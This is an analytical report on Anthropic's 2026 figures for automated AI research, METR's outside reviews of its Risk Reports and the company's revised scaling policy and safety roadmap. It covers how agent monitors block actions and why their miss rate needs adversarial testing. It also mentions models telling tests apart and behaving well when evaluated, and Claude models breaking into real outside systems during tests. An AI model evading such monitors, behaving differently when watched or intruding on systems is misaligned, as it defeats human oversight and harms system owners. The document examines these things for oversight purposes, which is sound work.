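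Kwa has a decent reply to the objection that AI may write wordier code. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. A switch from human to AI style can't explain much of that later rise. The reply is weaker against the objection that the added code may have little value, since people have more reason to write marginal code as it gets easier to write. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by sampling code from 2024 and 2026, removing every line not needed for the code to function, and having people grade the usefulness of the rest.

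Redwood's guess that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the speed of AI progress comes from a formula. The essay assumes that, with a fixed supply of chips, research speed is proportional to staff speed to the power of 0.55, and that research drives two thirds of AI progress while larger training runs drive the rest. If staff worked four times as fast, progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under the same formula, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast with Kwa's estimate and 1.2 times as fast with Redwood's.

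None of these crosses the threshold, but according to the essay an exponent of 0.7 is also somewhat plausible, and a fourfold gain would then cross it. Outsiders had little better evidence until November, when METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

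### How Anthropic built the September measures

The September post appeared days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) presented the measures as a contribution to that plan, because other companies could adopt the same methods.

Anthropic measured automation on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL3 AI collaborates with a person, and at AL4 it leads, meaning a person sets a goal and checks the result while AI does most of the work in between. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays Anthropic's example of AL4. A data pipeline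 breaks overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a fix, runs the pipeline again and writes up what it did.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and arranged them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned levels on the AL scale. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

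This is a better measure of automation than lines of code because it covers work that produces no code and padding cannot inflate it. But Anthropic concedes that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective, and a lot of the work is rated just below it. If more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or higher and 26% is at AL4, at least 64% is at AL3. A slightly more generous evaluator that moved one in ten of those tasks up to AL4 would raise the headline figure from 26% to about 32%. Since the evaluator is a version of Claude, human graders should at least check a sample. The measure also does not show how much time AI saves, because a person can hand over a task and then spend just as long checking the result.

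The oversight figures cover two monitoring systems. The first checks each agent's actions before they take effect and can block them. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's internal platform at any moment. In August they made over a billion decisions, and the system blocked about 0.002% of them, or at least 20,000. The second system reviews actions afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Software narrows these down to the roughly 50 most serious, which go to human reviewers.

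These counts show outsiders how much the monitors block, but not how much they miss. The number of blocks in August could have been the same whether agents attempted 21,000 dangerous actions or 200,000. A fall in the block rate could mean safer agents or a worse monitor. To find the miss rate, someone has to try to get bad actions past the system, as the METR and Redwood employees did at OpenAI.

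Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in a single week, 13 to 20 July. IT之家 reports several reasons why this may understate the effort. The estimate leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as a separate pool of computing power that runs safety classifiers. Safety research also tends to need fewer chips than training a frontier model, and one week is a short sample. If safety work used 6 out of 100 units of computing power and a new training run added 50 more, the share would drop to 4% without any cut to safety research.

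Press reports disagree about what an accompanying figure of about 12% measures. IT之家 and 吕 report that it is safety's share of the computing power used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that it is AI-driven research's share of all research computing power. The first reading would mean that safety gets a larger share of the research Claude drives than of research overall, while the second is unrelated to safety. Both are consistent with the 6% figure for safety's overall share. The agreement between IT之家 and 吕 is only slight evidence for the first reading, because both could have misread the same sentence, so the 12% is too uncertain to use in any argument.

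A big advantage of computing power as a measure is that outsiders may eventually be able to check it. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measures like these. The September numbers came from Anthropic alone.

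### What independent researchers would add

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Anthropic's figures are among the most detailed of these releases, but they cover only part of what outside researchers have asked for. The table compares them with eleven of the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose.

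| Proposed metric | Anthropic's main June and September figures |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Yes, including the code speed-up test |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | No |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Yes, but with no separate result for safety teams |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | No, only the level of automation across all tasks |
| How researchers divide their time | No |
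| Reviews of how well oversight worked | In part: a test of whether automated review would have caught past bugs |
| Incidents of AI subverting instructions or controls | Only totals of blocked and flagged actions |
| Number of researchers | No |
| Distribution of computing power | One week |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital | No |
| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | No |

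Data on how researchers divide their time would be especially useful, and Chan and colleagues consider it one of the more feasible places to start. The three versions of Kwa's model imply that Anthropic's staff now spend 17%, 50% or 83% of their time coding, so even a rough time survey could rule out some versions. The survey would also show how much of the time that AI saves goes into checking its work.

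The lack of separate figures for safety and capabilities research is more serious. Chan and colleagues want companies to track both, since safety research may be harder to automate, partly because it is harder to measure. If AI doubled the pace of capabilities research without speeding up safety research, Anthropic's figure could still be 26%. The share of computing power that goes to safety doesn't resolve this, because it measures the resources the company uses rather than what it learns.

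A company may track metrics that it leaves out of its blog posts. Chan and colleagues accept that some of this information is commercially sensitive, and suggest that governments collect it in confidence and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. The metrics they propose include subversion incidents and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, neither of which the public can estimate.

### Whether the two companies' figures can be compared

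Anthropic's 76% success rate on its most open-ended tasks in May and OpenAI's 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks in October do not show that Anthropic was far ahead. OpenAI groups tasks by how long they would take a person, while Anthropic groups them by how open-ended they are. One of the tasks in Anthropic's hardest group, diagnosing a mysterious crash that hit tens of thousands of training jobs, would have taken a person two to three days, but another open-ended problem might take twenty minutes. Each company also uses an AI grader with its own criteria for success, and each company's staff choose which tasks to give the agents.

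The figures on how much agents run are closer to comparable. OpenAI reported 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents run around the clock, they complete 90,000 such workdays a day. That would be 30 per researcher if Anthropic has 3,000 researchers, or 10 if it has 9,000. The comparison therefore needs a headcount, which is one of the missing metrics, and a common rule for counting agents that are waiting or that work for other agents. Even then, it would only compare how much agents run, and the company whose agents run more might just be using them more wastefully.

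OpenAI's posts include nothing comparable to Anthropic's automation levels. OpenAI could apply the Epoch scale to its own work, but the results would be comparable only if it drew the line between collaborating and leading where Anthropic does. To keep that line consistent, one group of outside evaluators could grade samples of tasks from both companies.

Using different methods, both companies reported a steep rise in how much agents did during 2026 and found that people still made most of the decisions about what to work on. A quirk of one method is less likely to explain results that two rivals share, though both have similar reasons to emphasise fast progress.

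The companies have since published one measure in common, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November Jakub Pachocki released OpenAI's record of it and proposed that developers set common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only after getting better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives Anthropic's curve and discusses the measure's drawbacks.

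Loss is much harder to redefine than "leads" or "intern", but two companies' loss values are comparable only if they test on the same text. Loss also leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns to write code and solve science problems. Because loss measures only the model, two companies with identical loss curves could differ widely in the share of research that people still do.

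## Anthropic's Risk Reports and what an outside reviewer found

Anthropic also uses its figures on research automation in its Risk Reports, where it argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. It published the first report in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, as its safety policy requires. METR reviewed parts of both and saw unpublished internal material, so its reviews come closest to a direct test of a developer's published risk claims.

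The arrangement began with a pilot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. METR received drafts with and without redactions, so it could see what the public version would omit.

### How a Risk Report makes its case

The August report is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026, according to a blogger's guide for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report's subjects include automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it odd that Anthropic did not count cyberattacks among the main dangers.

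Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case on misalignment into eight claims. Two of them concern a model with severe misalignment that affects everything it does and has gone undetected. Anthropic claims that such a model is very unlikely to exist, and that the company's safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if one did. If, for example, "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of catastrophe by this route is at most 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. A critic who puts the first number at 10% gets at most 4%, and can point to the exact claim they dispute.

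Anthropic offers four lines of evidence that its models have no such hidden problem: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the models in question, and tests of the finished models. Four lines of evidence are better than one if they would fail for different reasons, but a model that recognises when it is being tested could look well behaved in several of them at once. Anthropic acknowledges this serious limitation in the report. METR's *Notes* (2026) describe a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, which found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart.

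METR judges a report's reasoning and conclusion separately, so it can accept the conclusion but reject the argument for it, as it did with the February report.

### The February report

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

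Several of METR's objections concerned a survey in which Anthropic asked staff about their use of the model. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative.

Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all 20 say no. Because the sample is so small, that result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about 14% of all staff saying yes. If one of the 20 had left the question blank, the upper limit would rise only to 15%. But that employee might have been the only one to say yes, which could be the most informative answer in the survey.

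A broader objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up AI research before it could fully automate the work. By August this had become the main question.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This is decent evidence about a model that many people have been using for weeks, but it would not have been available when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model, and it never becomes available for a model that stays inside the company.

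METR published two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one that took into account the corrections it expected Anthropic to make before publication. It recommended that people read the original review. METR (2026) likewise reviewed two versions of Anthropic's separate report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. Keeping the first review public is a good practice, because if METR had raised its objections privately, readers would have seen only a corrected report and might have concluded that Anthropic had got it right the first time.

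Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR did not assess in its February review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

### The August report and the factor of two

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also retroactively raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that one of its safety classifiers had had a gap for eleven months. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but it was less confident because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, so those tests could no longer measure improvement.

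Anthropic also told the public that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this on the day the report was published. METR later read the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

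Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

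Anthropic's public statement may well have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but readers could not tell how close the company was to the threshold. If acceleration rises by 0.1 a month, a company at 1.2 reaches two in eight months, while a company at 1.97 reaches it in about nine days. METR's overall verdict was that the public report "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

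The wording of Anthropic's policy strengthens METR's case. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July. Anthropic meets its threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes, or expects, overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating the work rather than to more computing power or other inputs. A company whose indicator is at 1.97 and rising has good reason to expect a doubling. But Anthropic thought its central estimate was probably too high, and METR said only that a crossing was plausible. The evidence from July does not settle whether the company had met the threshold.

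### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation and published the results of both on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation lasted from 12 August to 29 October, included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, and occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees. That is roughly half a year of one person's work. METR's data included test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

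Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Some members disagreed, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. METR's main estimate was that scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

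METR could include unreleased models on the timeline, dating each by the day most Anthropic employees got access. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then progressed at its old rate. The newer internal models make a lasting change of pace more plausible. Outsiders could not have collected this evidence themselves, and it is probably the best argument for giving evaluators internal access.

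The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how much harder the hardest tasks are than the next hardest. The larger that gap is, the more a model has improved when it starts solving the hardest tasks. Different assumptions gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or Anthropic tunes its models to these tests less than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low, the actual acceleration was smaller than measured.

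The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate from the period before AI helped much. If that rate was 20% higher than the average METR used, a 1.9-fold acceleration becomes about 1.6-fold when measured against the threshold's baseline.

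### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus.

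The 80% can be read as AI's share of the extra speed. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate, the extra speed is 0.9. AI supplies 80% of that, or 0.72, so AI's contribution alone would bring progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. Applying the same calculation to METR's other results shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of analysis.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before | Pace if only AI's 80% share had occurred |
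|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternatives | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Highest of the alternatives | 2.9 | 2.5 |

A speed-up of 1.7 times is higher than the sceptics had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Under Redwood's formula for converting staff speed into overall progress, 1.7 corresponds to staff working nearly four times as fast. That is close to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March and that Redwood had doubted, though the staff were using better models by October.

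In informal Slack polls in October, employees gave much higher estimates than before, saying on average that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster. Under the same formula, a twelvefold gain would mean progress at almost three times the old rate, at the top of METR's range. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If the main analysis is roughly right, staff overestimated their speed about threefold, or much of that speed went into work that did little to improve the models.

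One interview suggests how the gain arises. A researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Kwa had inferred this from the code counts in July, but an interview with someone who does the work is better evidence for that explanation.

METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Its evidence comes mainly from tasks that a program or another model can grade. Choosing which experiment to run is harder to grade, so the pace on such work could be quite different.

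### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR did not endorse the redactions, saying they left the public relying on its judgement much more than would be ideal. It added a table of what it had seen but could not discuss.

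Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This defense is reasonable on safety grounds as well as commercial ones, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it could increase the danger.

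Some redactions limited outside scrutiny more than others. Readers can examine the argument about benchmark scores in some detail. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but outsiders know least about this finding because Anthropic removed the details of its bottlenecks and forecasts. This finding matters most for the future because the acceleration might not go beyond a doubling if chips or data were about to run short, but if nothing is in the way, each generation of models could help build the next one faster still.

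METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. An outsider who saw all of it might still disagree with METR.

Midway through the investigation, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so Anthropic's September estimate that safety research used about 6% of its research computing power still has no outside confirmation.

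### The terms of access

METR's engagements have had quite different rules.

| | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Review of the misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | Acceleration assessment, 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What METR could use | The companies' most capable internal models and non-public evidence | Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report | Internal data and interviews, but no hands-on use of unreleased models |
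| Control over the conclusions | No company could approve the report | Anthropic could veto publication | METR had sole control |
| Right to redact | Each company, for non-public information about itself | Anthropic, for any part | Anthropic, for any non-public information |
| What the companies removed | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

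The engagement in which Anthropic had a veto led to no redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal report, so it probably contained little that Anthropic needed to hide. The November team had far more formal independence but also saw much more sensitive material, so Anthropic had much more to remove. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company has been.

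A review based on one document can find a bad argument, but it has little chance of finding a fact that the company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests, and had found three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff came across a set that the scan had missed, which turned out to include a fourth case. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Preparing evidence for an outsider was enough to expose the fourth case, without METR having to find it.

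Under another unusual term of the four-company report, companies could leave without METR telling anyone. This probably made them more willing to join, since a failed pilot would not embarrass them. But it also means the list of participants may be incomplete, because a company with bad results could have quit to avoid publicity. METR wrote a private report for each company that stayed, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

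METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the November assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. METR depends on companies for access, however, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access in future. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

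### Embedded evaluators

The November assessment was also an early trial of embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within a company for long periods and see much of what employees see. METR had tried this on a smaller scale before. Its progress report for June (METR, 2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer permanently give outside teams such access, and compared these teams to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the general idea.

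Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic argues that some safety information is too useful to attackers or competitors to publish, so evaluators should study it and report their conclusions.

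Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

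Gyges wrote this in September, and the November assessment supports some of his case. Anthropic could decline individual requests and drop a whole line of inquiry, and a team of two and a half people had no way to compel the company to cooperate. A bank supervisor with legal powers would not have had to accept those refusals. Gyges looks less right about independence. METR published its view that Anthropic's Risk Report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, even though Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that same month. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have softened or omitted that criticism.

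Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report. After the August report, Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not done so and urged it to request one next time. A review requested by the trust would at least not depend on management choosing to invite one.

### Whether the check came in time

METR published its assessment 83 days after Anthropic published the August Risk Report, and 113 days after the date of the models it assessed. If Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, it made as much progress in those 83 days as it used to make in just over five months.

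In the meantime, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 around late September. According to Mowshowitz, its system card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The system card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, put it at about 1.7 times. So the public got some updates between August and November, and a careful reader could have seen the figure approaching two. But all of these numbers came from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company had yet confirmed them.

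METR's team started work at Anthropic two days before the August report came out. The work took 78 days, and METR published a week after finishing, so negotiating the redactions does not seem to have added much delay. The team spent most of its time learning how the company works, which a permanent team would not have to repeat for each report. A permanent team could perhaps publish its view of a future Risk Report on the day the report comes out.

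An earlier answer would have been useful even though METR agreed that the risk was low. Someone who read in August that Anthropic was below its early warning threshold had reason to think there was still time to prepare. Almost four months had passed by the time METR said it was plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July.

### What changed

Forecasters reacted fastest. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They now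 give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

That is a large revision to base mainly on such an uncertain number. A milestone four years away at the old pace would be two years away at twice the pace, about three years away at 1.3 times, and 16 months away at three times. METR would have found any of these speedups unsurprising, and these calculations all assume that the acceleration does not increase. Cotra shows that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year.

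Mowshowitz thought people should have revised their views earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid acceleration for months. The assessment roughly confirmed their account. But outsiders had good reasons to discount the companies' claims, since both benefit from appearing to be ahead. An estimate from a group without that incentive deserves more weight, even when the number is nearly the same.

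The assessment's effect on Anthropic is harder to trace. In the same week, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is much closer to METR's view than its public August report was. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Anthropic knew what METR had been examining, but it also had three more months of its own data, so the assessment may not have influenced what it told investors.

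The assessment also has not made the redacted evidence available to anyone with the power to act on it. Mowshowitz backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then see what the company expects to happen next, and keeping the material confidential would largely address Anthropic's objection that disclosure would help its competitors.

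## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap and the commitments it replaced

The threshold that METR thought Anthropic might have crossed in July comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Until version 3.0 of that policy took effect on 24 February 2026, crossing a threshold required Anthropic to have specific safeguards ready or to stop. Version 3.0 removed most of those conditions. In their place, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it grades its own progress toward the roadmap's goals.

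### From conditions to goals

Older versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used if-then rules. Version 2.2 (2025) matched capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. For example, once a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to meet ASL-3, which covers both misuse and theft of the model. If Anthropic was not ready, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that, it had to withdraw the model, and it could not train an equally capable one until its security was good enough.

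Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards are now industry recommendations.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | A "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | On the industry-wide safeguards: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
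| If safeguards are late | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Roadmap goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |
| If AI dramatically speeds up AI research | Anthropic must have security that can stop state-backed thieves | Anthropic recommends such security to the industry and pursues its own roadmap goals |
| What rivals do | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if its rivals have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |

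Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, and still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do.

Anthropic (2026) explained that it had been hard to tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. They passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time the results came in. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the later safeguards may be impossible for any company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security as "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argues that if it stopped alone,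 the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop development, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but expected more honest risk assessments once a bad finding could no longer force a stop. The evidence since then is mixed. METR found that the August Risk Report understated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, even though crossing the threshold would no longer have required an automatic pause.

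### The red-teaming goal from start to finish

A roadmap goal has a target date, a description of what would count as success, and usually a statement of how confident Anthropic is. Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals* (2026), preserves the original wording of goals the company has completed or changed, so readers can compare that wording with the grade each goal received.

On 19 February 2026 Anthropic set a goal for its internal red-teaming, in which it attacks its own safeguards to find weaknesses. It already ran bug bounties, paying outsiders who found ways past the filters that stop its models from helping with weapons. By 1 January 2027 it wanted an in-house method that could find at least as much as all the bounty participants combined, and it would write a report comparing the two. It described its confidence of succeeding as "moderate" because this was a research problem.

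Anthropic announced on 19 October that it had met the goal on 6 October, 87 days early. It had compared its system with the best human submissions from the bounties on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

This is the most precise grade on the roadmap, and it is good evidence that Anthropic built something useful. But the published comparison covered only the biological filters, while the goal also included chemical weapons. The comparison also measured the in-house system against the best submission on each question, rather than against all the submissions together. If 15 people each found a different weakness and the system found one more serious than any of theirs, the system would win, but fixing that weakness could leave the other 15 open.

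Anthropic judged its findings more substantial in aggregate, which was the test it had set. It supported this judgment with one paragraph and promised a longer post. It could let an outside evaluator check the judgment by reading the full comparison in confidence, which would avoid helping attackers.

### All twelve goals

Anthropic set eight goals in February and has added four since. The table gives their status when Anthropic last updated the roadmap, on 19 October.

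| Goal | Original target | Result | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, recorded on 2 April | Descriptions of two projects |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March | The completion date, but not the report |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July | The proposals |
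| Uphold Claude's Constitution, the document on how Claude should behave | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, retired in October | The Constitution, and test results in system cards and Risk Reports |
| Outperform the bug bounties | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October | Summary figures |
| Plan a small, highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" | A short account |
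| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met | A short account |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Pending | |
| Monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Pending | |
| Improve security across the board | 1 July 2027 | Pending, widened in October | |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Pending | |
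| Propose ways for governments to target the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Pending | |

Anthropic met four goals on time or within a day, recorded one as met a week after the target, postponed one and then largely met it, and retired one. Five are pending. Anthropic graded all seven closed goals itself, and the policy proposals are the only one an outsider can fully check just by reading what the company published.

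The goals also vary a lot in difficulty. To meet two of the early ones, Anthropic only had to start some projects and write a report. It could meet the January goal on the pace of AI development by explaining publicly why it had decided against a proposal, so it would miss that goal only if it published nothing. Most of the hard work is in the pending security and monitoring goals. The confidence statements are also too vague to score. If "moderate confidence" meant 60%, outsiders could eventually check whether Anthropic met about six in ten such goals.

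Still, the log contains things a company interested only in its image would have left out. Anthropic recorded that it had once published the wrong deadline. In May it wrote that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, and in October it wrote that it planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon. Anthropic had also volunteered minor failures earlier, disclosing in 2024 that it had finished a round of model tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

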